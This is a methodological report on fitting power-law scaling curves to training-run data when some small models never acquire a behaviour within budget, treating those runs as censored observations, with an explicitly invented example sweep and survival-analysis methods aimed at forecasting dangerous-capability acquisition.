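# Treating small models that never acquire a behaviour as censored data in scaling fits

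## What a failed run in a scaling sweep tells us

In a scaling sweep, researchers train models of several sizes by the same recipe and record how some quantity changes with size. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers use most sweeps to make forecasts by fitting a curve to the results from small models and extending it to a model that is too large or too expensive to test.

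The scaling fits in this report estimate how much training a model needs before it shows a behaviour by some fixed criterion. Suppose a company has a large model that will not help with dangerous chemistry, and wants to know how much further training would change that. It could train the model until it did help, but that is expensive and produces the model the company was worried about. Outside researchers often have no access to the model's parameters. Both can instead measure the training needed in smaller open models, which anyone may download and train further, and extrapolate to the large one.

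Safety work already includes forecasts from small models, some of them quite informal. *The Missing Half* (2026), a study of safety risks that arise during training, tested only small models because it had limited computing power. It conjectures that larger models would not score much lower on risk, based on the trend between the 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open model family. The reasoning is the same, although the trend is in a risk score rather than a cost, and the larger model is only 3.5 times the size of the smaller one.

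*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a more careful attempt by Snell and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned small models on a target task, training them further on a narrow set of examples. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would, and they fitted a law for how the size of this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. The law predicts whether an ability will emerge in models trained with up to four times more compute. That range is short for researchers who have measured models of 10 billion parameters and want to predict the abilities of one with several hundred billion.

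Outside assessors also want such forecasts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers partly on how their capability assessments allow for improvements after the main training, and one framework scored 25 per cent on that criterion.

### Size, seed, budget and the power law

The curve that researchers usually try first is a power law:

cost = a × N^(−b)

Here N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants that the researcher estimates from the data. Under a power law, a given ratio of sizes always goes with the same ratio of costs. If b is 1, a model ten times larger needs a tenth of the training, whether the comparison is between 0.1 and 1 billion parameters or between 10 and 100 billion. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

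log cost = log a − b log N

which is a straight line with slope −b. This is why both axes are logarithmic. A straight line is easy to fit, easy to check by eye and easy to extend.

Another reason to put running time on a logarithmic scale is that it cannot fall below zero and a few runs take far longer than the rest. Eggensperger, Haase and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Model-based Optimization with Right-Censored Observations*, model the logarithm of running time for these reasons, and they note that "time" can also mean training steps or passes through the data.

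In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small Transformers (the standard architecture of language models) on modular division, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed prime and every answer is a whole number below that prime. They recorded the first epoch, or pass through the training data, at which a model answered 99 per cent of unseen problems correctly. The number of epochs fell roughly as N to the power −1.11, where N is the number of parameters, so a model with ten times the parameters needed about a thirteenth as many epochs.

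The power law is still an assumption, and the same paper shows how it can fail. When Song and Ye had the networks memorise random labels, the time this took followed an exponential in the ratio of the data's information content to the model's capacity. As models grow, that ratio shrinks towards zero and the fitted time levels off near 12 epochs, whereas a power law fitted to the smaller models would have kept falling.

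A point on such a plot also depends on luck. A run's seed sets its starting parameters and the order of its training data, and runs that differ only in seed can end differently. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but gets unseen ones right only much later. On one task, 177 of 1,000 runs with different seeds finished with at least 95 per cent accuracy on unseen examples. On another task, networks grokked consistently, whatever the seed. A researcher who trained one run per size on the first task would learn very little about the effect of size.

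Finally, every run has a budget, which is the most training the researcher allows it. Song and Ye allowed up to 5,000 epochs in their main sweep. In the example below, the budget is 10,000 steps, where a step is one update of the parameters.

### A cost above 10,000 steps

If a run reaches 10,000 steps without showing the behaviour, the researcher knows that the model needs more than 10,000 steps to acquire it. This lower bound is less informative than an exact measurement, but it is not a missing value, and the run does not show that the model would never acquire the behaviour with more training.

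Standard regression software cannot accept "more than 10,000" as a value. *DeepSurv*, a paper on medical prediction, notes that ordinary methods treat such a case as missing data and that analysts typically discard it, which can bias the model. Song and Ye discarded the 1,076 of 4,400 runs in their memorisation sweep that never reached the threshold, and fitted the remaining 3,324. At 105 of the 440 combinations of model size and data set, all ten seeds failed, so the fit includes no data from those combinations. Song and Ye disclose this and warn that their averages describe completion within the training budget.

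*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) reports two mean times. The first covers only the successful runs and is given with a count of them. The second covers all runs and enters each run that never crossed the threshold as 50,000 epochs, the cap. The second mean is a valid measure of the average training a run uses before it succeeds or hits the cap, but it changes with the cap, so it cannot stand in for the training time needed to acquire the behaviour.

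Engineers who test how long parts last have dealt with this problem for decades. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from NIST, the US standards institute, works through a test of 20 units that ends at 500 hours. Ten units fail, at times between 54 and 386 hours, and the other ten still work at the end. The ten failure times average 277 hours, which underestimates the average life because it leaves out the units that last longest. Entering 500 hours for each survivor raises the average to 389, which is still too low because every survivor would last beyond 500. NIST simulated the lifetimes from a known distribution, whose mean is about 451 hours.

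Statisticians call the ten survivors right-censored because we know only that their lifetimes lie to the right of 500 hours on the time axis, where the test ended. Two functions describe such data. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) defines both for cancer studies, where the event is a death or a relapse.

The survivor function is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. Writing T for the time of the event,

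S(t) = Pr(T > t)

In the life test, 15 of the 20 units still work after 300 hours, so the estimate of S(300) is 0.75. At 500 hours it is 0.5, and past that point the test provides no estimate.

The hazard is the rate at which the event happens among those that have not yet had it:

h(t) = the limit, as δ shrinks to zero, of Pr(t ≤ T < t + δ, given T ≥ t) / δ

One unit in 20 failed during the first hundred hours. Between 300 and 400 hours, 5 of the 15 units still working failed, so the hazard had risen a good deal. The survival function S(t) and the hazard function determine each other, since S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the total hazard accumulated up to t.

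Life-test methods apply directly to training runs, except that the word "failure" changes meaning. The event in a life test is a unit failing, whereas the event in a sweep is a run acquiring the behaviour, so a failed run corresponds to a unit that still works when the test ends. The survivor function becomes the probability that a run has not yet acquired the behaviour after t steps, and the hazard becomes the rate at which runs that have not yet acquired it do so.

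Standard methods for censored data assume that stopping is unrelated to what would have happened next, as Clark and colleagues explain. This holds if the researcher gives every run the same budget in advance, such as 10,000 steps, but not if the researcher stops runs that look stuck, since those runs probably had longer to go than the others before acquiring the behaviour.

### An invented sweep

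The sweep below is invented. It has five model sizes, four seeds at each size, and a budget of 10,000 steps (a base-10 logarithm of 4). Column x gives the base-10 logarithm of model size in billions of parameters.

| Size (billions) | x | Log10 cost of the four runs | Cost in steps (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | all four above 4 | all four above 10,000 |
| 0.32 | −0.5 | 3.7, 3.9, two above 4 | 5,010; 7,940; two above 10,000 |
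| 1 | 0 | 3.2, 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 | 1,580; 2,510; 3,980; 6,310 |
| 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.7, 2.9, 3.1, 3.3 | 500; 790; 1,260; 2,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8 | 160; 250; 400; 630 |

Fourteen runs acquired the behaviour and six did not. All twenty costs come from one rule:

log10 cost = 3.5 − x

with evenly spaced scatter of −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 around it at each size. This is a power law with b equal to 1. The typical cost is about 3,160 steps at 1 billion parameters, and it falls tenfold for every tenfold increase in size. At 100 billion parameters, far outside the sweep, the rule gives about 32 steps.

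The rule also gives the number of steps each failed run would have needed if the budget had not stopped it. The two failed runs at 0.32 billion parameters would have succeeded after about 12,600 and 20,000 steps, and the four at 0.1 billion after about 15,800, 25,100, 39,800 and 63,100. A researcher with a real sweep never sees these numbers, but here anyone can use them to check a method's answer.

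At 0.32 billion parameters, the true average of the four log costs is 4.0. Dropping the two failed runs lowers the average to 3.8, and using the budget as their cost lowers it to 3.9. Either way, the small-model end of the fitted line is too low, which makes the line too flat and the forecast for a large model too high. For a dangerous behaviour, this error is unsafe because it makes the large model look further from acquiring the behaviour than it is.

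All four runs at 0.1 billion parameters failed to acquire the behaviour within 10,000 steps, so there is no measured acquisition time at that size, but the failures still constrain the curve. If a curve predicts that half the runs at that size succeed within 10,000 steps, the chance of four failures is one in sixteen. If it predicts a typical acquisition time of 5,000 steps, with scatter like that at the other sizes, four failures are very unlikely. Four failures are expected if the typical time is 30,000 steps, but they fit a typical time of 300,000 steps equally well, because each failure sets only a lower limit on the acquisition time.

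Failed runs are therefore a weak substitute for successful ones. NIST's rule of thumb is that the precision of an estimate depends on the number of events and hardly at all on the number of units tested, so five failures among ten units give a more precise estimate than two among a thousand. By that standard, the informative runs in the hypothetical sweep are the fourteen that acquired the behaviour, and none of them is at the smallest size.

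The six failures leave a forecaster with three questions:

1. How should a fit include a run whose cost is only a lower limit?
2. Would the models that failed ever have succeeded, given more training?
3. Do small models that fail bear on the large model at all?

The life test shows that discarding the survivors and entering them at the cutoff are both wrong. A sound fitting method has to treat each survivor's value as "above 10,000".

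It is harder to tell whether the failed models would ever have succeeded. The invented sweep was built so that they would, but nothing in the table proves it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) separates small models that are merely undertrained from those that would miss part of what a larger model learns even with unlimited data. Within a fixed budget, the two can look alike. Running four seeds does not help much. If 17.7 per cent of seeds succeed, as in the grokking task with 1,000 runs, four independent runs will all fail about 46 per cent of the time.

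Small models are evidence about large ones only if the same curve fits both. A forecaster who extends the curve to 100 billion parameters assumes that it does, and that the behaviour does not appear abruptly at some size beyond the sweep. A mistake here would matter because, as *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a model that suddenly gains a dangerous skill is far harder to manage and contain than one whose abilities develop predictably.

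## Defining acquisition and recording each run

The invented sweep records exactly how much training each of its fourteen successful models needed to acquire the behaviour. A real sweep rarely can, because the researcher tests each model only at checkpoints, which may be hundreds of steps apart. The researcher also has to decide what counts as showing the behaviour and when to stop training a model that hasn't shown it. These choices can change the fitted curve considerably, so it is best to make them before the first run starts.

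### An absolute criterion

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained six small models, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as sorting, addition and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, which makes 144 combinations of task, level and model. Billa counts a combination as acquired when the model gets at least half of 1,000 test examples right at three checkpoints in a row, and 142 of the 144 met this criterion. Each model learned all its tasks in a single training run, so the 144 results are not independent, and Billa puts the effective number closer to 48.

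This criterion is absolute, so every model must reach the same score. A relative criterion would instead require a fraction of the run's own best score, such as half. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used that rule but abandoned it after it failed twice, once because of a single outlying score late in training. Relative criteria are also poorly suited to fitting how much training a model needs to acquire a behaviour, because a run's best score is unknown until the run ends, and a run that stopped early might have scored higher later.

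In Billa's data, the time of acquisition depends heavily on the measure used. Billa recorded both accuracy and the log-probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, which tends to improve gradually where accuracy jumps. Log-probability crossed the midpoint between its initial and final values 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy crossed 50 per cent. At that midpoint, accuracy was typically between 0 and 15 per cent, so the model could not yet do the task.

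A factor of 3 to 15 is 0.5 to 1.2 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If every run in the invented sweep met a weaker criterion after a fifth of the training, the logarithm of the training each run needed would fall by 0.7, and 19 of the 20 runs would succeed within the budget instead of 14. The fit would look much better supported, but it would predict when improvement starts rather than when the model acquires the ability. If the factor also varied with model size, the slope would change. Because almost any run that improves will cross its own midpoint, a midpoint criterion can record acquisition even for a model that never learns the task.

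An absolute criterion must still be well above the score expected from guessing. Fifty per cent is a demanding score for multiplication, but it is the chance level for Billa's parity task, where the only answers are "odd" and "even". If each check used fresh examples, a model that guessed would get at least 500 of 1,000 right about half the time, and three times in a row about one time in eight. With a check every 100 steps, its first streak of three would begin at about step 1,200 on average. Billa's eighteen acquisition times for parity average 1,450 steps and show no steady trend with model size, so some of them may reflect guessing, which a threshold of 75 per cent would have ruled out.

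### Requiring the behaviour to last

A single good score can be luck, and the more often a researcher checks, the more lucky scores there will be. In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) used tasks so small that the highest accuracy the training data made possible on unseen examples could be calculated. None of 144 runs significantly exceeded this ceiling in final accuracy, but four appeared to when Ootani used each run's best score instead. Ootani checked each run about 150 times, on only 30 unseen examples each time, and the best of 150 noisy scores is bound to overstate the model's accuracy.

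Ootani therefore requires 70 per cent accuracy at two consecutive checks. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires three, because accuracy can swing back and forth across the threshold at high learning rates, when each update changes the parameters a lot. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* requires four. All three date the event to the first check in the streak, not the last.

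Requiring longer streaks causes a small problem near the end of the budget, where a run may first pass with too few checks left to confirm it. Suppose the researcher in the invented sweep checks every 1,000 steps and requires three consecutive passes. A run that first passes at 8,000 steps can be confirmed at 9,000 and 10,000. A run that first passes at 9,000 has only one more check, at 10,000, so the researcher can only record it as "above 8,000". The researcher can avoid this by planning two confirming checks beyond the budget for every run.

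### Two bounds and a reason

The training budget needs to be fixed before training starts because many recipes lower the learning rate according to the planned length of the run. In Billa's study, the rate falls to zero at the last planned step. A run planned for 200,000 steps therefore differs from one planned for 100,000 almost from the start, and continuing a run after the rate has reached zero would teach the model nothing. A result of "more than 100,000 steps" applies to a particular schedule, so the schedule belongs in the log with the number.

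For each run, the log should include a lower bound on the training needed to acquire the behaviour, an upper bound if there is one, and the reason training stopped. The lower bound is the amount of training at the last check before the streak of passes began, and the upper bound is the amount at the first check in the streak. A run with both bounds is interval-censored, meaning that the model acquired the behaviour somewhere between the two.

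Some models already show the behaviour at the first check. The amount of training they needed to acquire it is left-censored, meaning that it has an upper bound but no useful lower one. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients whom doctors first examine three months after surgery. If a patient's cancer has already returned, the doctors know only that it took less than three months. A model that passes before any further training is the extreme case. A model that fails at step 0 and passes at step 100 has almost the same problem on a logarithmic axis, because its lower bound is zero, which has no logarithm.

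Left-censoring causes the largest errors among large models if they learn fastest. In the invented sweep, with a check every 1,000 steps, all four runs at 10 billion parameters pass at the first check. A researcher who records 1,000 steps to acquisition for each run gets an average log10 of 3.0, when the true average is 2.5. This overstates the number of steps about threefold at the model size closest to the forecast's target.

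Frequent checks early in training reduce the relative uncertainty about when a model acquired a behaviour. Billa checked every 100 steps up to 10,000, every 500 up to 50,000, and every 2,000 after that. An event between 52,000 and 54,000 steps is uncertain by only 4 per cent, whereas one between 100 and 200 is uncertain by a factor of two. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) date each event at the midpoint of its interval, which does little harm when the interval is narrow. Recording both bounds lets analysts decide later whether to use the midpoint.

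The table below puts some of Billa's results into this form, using the published acquisition steps and checkpoint spacing.

| Model size | Task | Lower bound (steps) | Upper bound (steps) | Reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | Two-digit multiplication | 100,000 | none | Budget of 100,000 reached |
| 1.8 million | Two-digit multiplication | 52,000 | 54,000 | Budget of 100,000 reached |
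| 85 million | Two-digit multiplication | 42,500 | 43,000 | Budget of 200,000 reached |
| 151 million | Two-digit multiplication | 18,000 | none | Compute ran out; 200,000 planned |
| 151 million | Comparing two-digit numbers | 0 | 100 | Compute ran out; 200,000 planned |

The first and fourth rows are the two combinations out of 144 that did not meet the criterion. Billa's full table of results shows both as a dash, but Billa explains in the text that they missed it for different reasons. The smallest model trained for its full 100,000 steps and never crossed 50 per cent. Billa stopped the largest at 18,000 steps for lack of compute, when the four models in between had needed between 43,000 and 56,000. A reader who saw only the dashes might conclude that both the smallest and the largest model were unable to learn two-digit multiplication.

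The smallest model's lower bound is nearly twice the highest measured training requirement, so it supports a fitted curve that rises towards small sizes. The largest model's bound is less than half the lowest measured requirement, so it rules out almost nothing. Giving both runs the same code, such as "failed", would lose this difference.

The reason recorded for stopping a run should describe what happened, such as "budget reached", rather than guess at a cause, such as "cannot learn". That guess would have been risky here, because in a side experiment Billa froze one of the smallest model's two layers for the first 1,000 steps, and that model did acquire two-digit multiplication, at step 84,000. Howe sorts runs without the event into those that needed more budget, those that learned the wrong structure, and those built so that the ability could not form, but the first two can look the same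 when the run stops.

The log also has to include every run that anyone started. *Mapping the Emergence* analyses the first 30 runs that meet its criteria on one task, and on another it keeps the 24 of 508 whose accuracy rose without reversals. That selection suits a study of how grokking unfolds, and the paper states its rules, but a scaling fit must also include the failed runs.

### When stopping depends on progress

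Ending a run early because it looks unlikely to acquire the behaviour saves compute, but it makes the censoring informative. The standard methods for censored data are then no longer valid.

The four runs at 0.32 billion parameters would acquire the behaviour after 5,010, 7,940, 12,600 and 20,000 steps. If the researcher checks them at 5,000 steps, continues the two whose scores are rising and stops the two whose scores are flat, a standard estimate will be wrong, because it assumes that the stopped runs would have gone on like the continued ones. Both continued runs succeed by 7,940 steps, so the estimate is that all runs at this size succeed by then. If all four had continued to 10,000 steps, the estimate would have been half, which is correct.

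A run that stays flat for a long time can still succeed. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, 8 of 25 one-layer models trained with the ordinary recipe passed 95 per cent accuracy within the 50,000-epoch limit, after an average of 37,350 epochs. Stopping at 20,000 epochs would probably have missed most or all of these successes.

The bias can also go the other way. *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model*, a paper on medical statistics, notes that patients may leave a trial because they are getting worse or because they have recovered. Ending a training run early because it is obviously about to succeed is like a patient leaving after recovery. The paper also notes that the data cannot show whether stopping was unrelated to the outcome. This matters less in a sweep with a budget fixed in advance.

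If some runs have already stopped for bad reasons, the researcher can partly correct for it. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part IV*, suggest fitting the data under a best and a worst case. For the two flat runs above, the researcher would enter "above 5,000" in one fit and "above 10,000" in the other, and see how much the forecast changes. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes a more elaborate method, which gives extra weight to cases that stayed under observation but resembled those that dropped out. This method cannot help if the researcher stopped every flat run, because then there are no similar runs left to weight.

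Stopping a run for lack of money is usually harmless. Billa's largest model stopped early because of its cost, which depends on its size, and size is already in the fit. A machine failure is also harmless if it happens at random, and the run's lower bound is then its last check. However, the log should note any restart on different hardware. Ootani cites earlier work in which 16 to 19 per cent of seeds switched between grokking and not grokking when only the floating-point environment (how the machine rounds its arithmetic) changed, although the overall success rate stayed about the same.

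Diverged runs are harder to record. A run diverges when its loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, shoots up and does not recover. Divergence prevents the run from acquiring the behaviour, rather than interrupting it on the way, so statisticians would call it a competing risk. Suppose that the two slowest runs at 1 billion parameters diverge at step 2,000, and the other two succeed at steps 1,580 and 2,510. If the researcher enters the diverged runs as ordinary censored ones, the standard estimate is that all runs succeed by step 2,510, although only two of the four did. Clark and colleagues warn of this overestimate and recommend a method that counts each kind of event separately.

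Two in four is the right number if the question is how often this recipe produces the behaviour. If we expect the large run to have a more stable recipe, we need to estimate what the diverged runs would have done if they had not diverged. That requires assuming that divergence is unrelated to slow learning, which is false in this example.

### Behaviours that appear and are later lost

Acquisition is not always permanent. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints* trained 50 two-layer models for the full 50,000 epochs, 25 with the ordinary recipe and 25 with a modified one. All 50 passed 95 per cent accuracy at some point, but 22 of the ordinary models and 7 of the modified ones later fell back to or below that threshold at least once. At the end of training, 23 ordinary models and 20 modified ones were above it. The modified recipe was faster, and a researcher who stopped each run at its first success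 would have seen that advantage but missed the relapses and the difference in final outcomes. The paper advises stating in advance both a first-crossing outcome and a lasting or final one.

Language models can also lose abilities. Pythia is a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout their training. Howe found that the 70-million-parameter model partly lost its ability to continue repeated sequences late in training, when an internal score for that ability fell from 0.93 to 0.36. Billa tested the 410-million-parameter model on a logical deduction task, where accuracy peaked at 28 per cent and then dropped to 4 per cent. This model never acquired the ability under a 50 per cent criterion, but it may have acquired and then lost it under a 25 per cent criterion. Either entry can be correct, but a log with only the final score would omit the peak.

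In a fit of the compute needed to acquire a behaviour, the event should be the first time the behaviour lasts for the required streak. Later relapses and the final score should go in separate columns, so that a relapse does not turn a success back into a failed run. The need for this is especially clear with a dangerous ability, since anyone who saved the checkpoint at its peak still has a model with that ability.

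### Steps, FLOP or examples

So far, we have measured training in steps. Steps are easy to count, but a step of a large model takes far more computation than a step of a small one. Researchers measure computation by counting arithmetic operations, or FLOP. If every step uses the same amount of data, a run's FLOP grow roughly in proportion to model size times the number of steps.

In the invented sweep, a tenfold increase in size cuts the steps tenfold. The two changes cancel:

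| Size (billions) | Typical cost in steps | Size × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31,600 | 3,160 |
| 1 | 3,160 | 3,160 |
| 10 | 316 | 3,160 |

Larger models need far fewer steps to acquire the behaviour, but the FLOP required are the same at every size. If steps fall as N^(−b), FLOP change as N^(1−b), so with b equal to 0.5 a larger model would need fewer steps but more computation. Song and Ye's exponent of −1.11 for epochs becomes about −0.11 for FLOP, if an epoch contains the same data at every size. A model ten times larger then needs about 22 per cent less computation, compared with a thirteenfold drop in epochs.

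The unit of the budget also determines which runs fail. Suppose the researcher gives every run the FLOP that a 1-billion-parameter model uses in 10,000 steps. The 0.1-billion model gets 100,000 steps, and all four of its runs succeed, the slowest after 63,100. The 0.32-billion model gets 31,600 steps, also enough for all its runs. The 10-billion model gets 1,000 steps, but its slowest run needs only 630. All twenty runs in the sweep succeed, and if each uses its whole budget, the sweep takes about a third of the computation of the original design.

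That works neatly only because of the rule used to generate the invented data. If models of every size needed about 3,160 steps to acquire the behaviour, the same FLOP budget would stop the 10-billion-parameter model at 1,000 steps, and the largest models would fail instead of the smallest.

Batch size, the number of examples per step, is another reason to record more than the step count. Howe studied the gap between an early internal sign of an ability and the ability itself. Halving the batch size made that gap 2.35 times as long in steps but only about 18 per cent longer in examples, because each step used half as many. A log that includes steps, batch size, sequence length and model size lets a later analyst convert both bounds between units.

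Someone fine-tuning a model to give it a dangerous skill may have plenty of computing power but few good examples of the skill. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measure how many labelled examples a model needs to reach a target performance. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 30 tasks in fields such as law and medicine, with separate runs on 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 examples of each task. They wanted to use only 32 labelled examples to predict how performance grows with data, but their measurements also show every kind of censoring.

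If the target is 80 per cent accuracy, Je and Raffel's published scores show the model exceeding it on four tasks before any fine-tuning, so the number of examples needed for those tasks is left-censored. On three tasks, the model's best score after fine-tuning is still below the target, so the number is right-censored. For the other 23 tasks it is interval-censored, and the intervals are wide. If a model fails with 1,000 examples and passes with 2,500, the number it needs is uncertain by a factor of 2.5. On two of the three hardest tasks, broad tests of academic and medical knowledge, Je and Raffel doubled the data to 10,000 examples, but performance stayed below about 75 per cent of the human level.

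They use relative targets, rescaling each task so that 0 is the model's score before fine-tuning and 1 is the human level, or the model's best score if that is higher. This is reasonable for comparing tasks on one model. In a comparison across sizes, the target would change from model to model, since a larger model that started from a higher score would also have to reach a higher score to count as halfway there.

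When more data made performance worse, Je and Raffel kept the earlier, better score, reasoning that a practitioner would use the smaller data set. This is like counting a behaviour as acquired at its first success, even if the model later loses it.

The number of examples a model needs to acquire a behaviour also depends on how long it trains on them. Je and Raffel trained for at most 500 steps of 32 examples each, or 16,000 presentations, and stopped sooner if the model was no longer improving on held-out data. Each example could be shown up to 320 times in a set of 50, but only about three times in a set of 5,000. A model that misses the target with 5,000 examples may therefore need more passes through the same data rather than more examples.

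## Fitting the cost curve with failed runs included

Ordinary least squares, which finds the line with the smallest total squared error, cannot use a lower bound. A researcher who applies it to the invented sweep must either drop the six failed runs or make up step counts for them. The table shows the resulting forecasts at 100 billion parameters, where the rule that generated the data gives a median of 32 steps.

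| Treatment of the six failures | Slope of the line | Forecast at 100 billion (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | −0.91 | 42 |
| Enter the budget, 10,000 steps | −0.78 | 66 |
| Enter ten times the budget, 100,000 steps | −1.28 | 13 |
| True rule | −1.00 | 32 |

### Why the shortcuts tilt the line

Dropping the failed runs, or entering the budget as their cost, makes the fitted line too low for small models and therefore too high for large ones, where the forecast is made. Dropping them overstates the large model's cost by about a third, and entering the budget overstates it by a factor of two. *Staying Alive* (2026), a paper on survival prediction, warns of the same bias in models fitted only to completed cases.

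Entering 10,000 steps for each failed run gives a worse forecast than dropping the failed runs, even though it uses all the data. It gives the four runs at 0.1 billion parameters a log cost of 4.0, when their true average is 4.5, and these runs are at the end of the range, where points have the most influence on the slope. Without them, the fitted line gives 4.35 at that size, which is closer to the true average.

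Entering a penalty of ten times the budget reverses the error, but only because of the number chosen. In this sweep, each tenfold increase in the penalty cuts the forecast about fivefold. The forecast is 41 with a penalty of 20,000 steps and 2.6 with a penalty of a million. A penalty of about 28,600 steps would give the right answer, but a researcher would need to know the true line already to choose it.

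The direction of the bias depends on which runs fail. If the largest models ran out of budget first, as can happen when every run gets the same FLOP budget, dropping the failures would make the line too steep and the forecast too low. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) fits power laws for how training time grows with the difficulty of a recall task, rather than with model size. Two separate implementations gave exponents of 2.58 and 2.12, and removing one difficulty level, which had only two runs, lowered the second exponent to 1.7. Both fits use only runs that succeeded within the budget, and the paper warns that this can shift the exponent either way.

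### What each run adds to the likelihood

A better method computes the probability of the results under each candidate line, called the line's likelihood, and picks the line with the highest likelihood. This method can include a failed run without making up a cost for it, because every candidate line implies some probability that a run fails.

Let y be the base-10 logarithm of a run's cost, and suppose that at each size y follows a normal distribution with mean

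m(x) = α + βx

and standard deviation σ. The cost itself is then log-normal, and its median is 10 to the power m(x). Write φ for the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The contribution of each run depends on what the researcher knows about it:

- A run with a measured log cost y contributes the density at that point, (1/σ) φ((y − m(x))/σ).
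- A run that failed at log budget c contributes the probability of a cost above the budget, 1 − Φ((c − m(x))/σ).
- A run whose log cost lies between two checkpoints, l and u, contributes the difference of two probabilities, Φ((u − m(x))/σ) − Φ((l − m(x))/σ).

For a left-censored run, only the first term of that difference remains. The likelihood is the product of the contributions, and software searches for the α, β and σ that maximise its logarithm. *Bayes DistNet* (Tuero and Buro, 2021) derives the rules for finished and stopped runs the same way for algorithm running times. The rules work for any distribution of costs if the survivor function replaces 1 − Φ.

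The four failures at 0.1 billion parameters show how this works. The line from the capped fit gives a median log cost of 4.16 at that size. With that fit's scatter, the chance is 0.76 that one run exceeds the budget and 0.33 that all four do. Under the true line, the median is 4.5 and the chance of four failures is about 0.95. The failures are therefore evidence against the capped fit's flatter line, even though no one has assigned them a cost.

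Failed runs give only lower limits on cost, so they do not penalise a fitted line that is too high. Eggensperger and colleagues note this problem in neural networks trained with the same likelihood, whose predictions can be arbitrarily high where all the data are censored. A straight line avoids this because the successful runs at other sizes fix its slope, but the estimate at the smallest size then depends on the assumption that the line is straight.

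Economists call this the Tobit model, after James Tobin, who published it in 1958. Survival analysts call it an accelerated failure-time model with log-normal times. "Accelerated" means that a predictor speeds up or slows down the process by a constant factor. With a slope of −1, a model ten times larger acquires the behaviour ten times sooner, whether we compare the fastest, median or slowest runs. In R, the survreg function fits this model from a lower and an upper bound for each run.

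The likelihood depends on two assumptions about the runs. First, when a run stops must be unrelated to what would have happened if it had continued. *NeuralSurv* (2025), a paper on survival prediction, states this condition as the censoring time being independent of the event time, given the predictors.

Second, multiplying the runs' likelihood contributions assumes that the runs are independent. They may not be if a researcher uses the same few seeds at every size. In *In-Context Binding Capacity*, the success rate varied across 24 seeds about nine times as much as it would by chance if the runs were independent, so some seeds consistently succeeded more often than others. Resampling whole seeds, with all their runs, accounts for this when estimating the uncertainty.

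### The fit to the invented sweep

Maximising the likelihood for all twenty runs gives

log10 cost = 3.50 − 1.00x

with a scatter σ of 0.22. The forecast at 100 billion parameters is between 31 and 32 steps, and an approximate 95 per cent interval for the median runs from 14 to 72 steps. A single run at that size could vary more, from roughly 9 to 115 steps.

The match with the true rule is unusually close because the invented costs have the same even scatter at every size. With four random seeds per size, a correct method would usually miss by more, so the interval is a better guide to its accuracy than the forecast of 32. The interval also depends on the line staying straight for a further factor of ten in size, which the sweep cannot confirm.

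Dropping the failed runs gives a forecast of 42 steps, which is inside this interval, so in a sweep this small the bias is less serious than the sampling error. More seeds would reduce the sampling error but not the bias. With forty seeds per size instead of four, the interval would narrow to about 24 to 41 steps, while the forecast from successful runs alone would stay near 42.

Nearly all of the correction comes from the two failures at 0.32 billion parameters. The fit predicts that about half of the runs at that size will fail, so each failure is informative and pulls the line up. At 0.1 billion, the fit predicts that almost every run will fail, so the four failures there have little effect, and leaving them out moves the forecast by only about one step. A size at which some runs succeed and others fail is therefore much more useful for estimating the slope than one at which they all fail.

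### Replacing each failure by its expected value

Another way to fit the same line uses only ordinary regression, repeated several times. Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, describe this method, which Schmee and Hahn published in 1979:

1. Fit a line to the successful runs.
2. For each failed run, take the normal distribution that the line predicts, cut off the part below the budget, and use the mean of what remains as the run's cost.
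3. Refit the line to all the runs, and repeat from the second step until the line stops moving.

In the invented sweep, the first fitted line has a median log cost of 3.89 at 0.32 billion parameters. A run of that size that has already exceeded 4 has an expected log cost of 4.15, or about 14,200 steps, so each of the two failures at that size gets that value. The failures at 0.1 billion get 4.38, or about 24,000 steps. Refitting with these values steepens the slope from −0.91 to −0.95 and lowers the forecast from 42 to 38 steps. After more rounds, the values settle near 14,500 and 31,000 steps, and the forecast near 32.

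Unlike a fixed penalty, these values come from the data and differ between sizes. However, Hutter and colleagues point out that the procedure gives every failed run with the same predictors the same value, as if the researcher had measured it, so the fit looks more certain than it is. In the invented sweep, σ comes out at about 0.20 instead of 0.22. To correct this, Hutter and colleagues replace each failure with a random draw from the distribution above the budget instead of its mean.

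### A check by hand

Suppose that the hazard is constant, so that a run which has not yet acquired the behaviour has the same chance of doing so at every step. The survivor function is then exp(−t/μ), where μ is the mean cost, and the probability that four runs all fail for 10,000 steps is

exp(−40,000/μ)

This equals 5 per cent when μ is 40,000/ln 20, or about 13,350 steps. The four failures at 0.1 billion parameters therefore imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that the mean cost is at least that high. The true mean of the four is about 36,000 steps.

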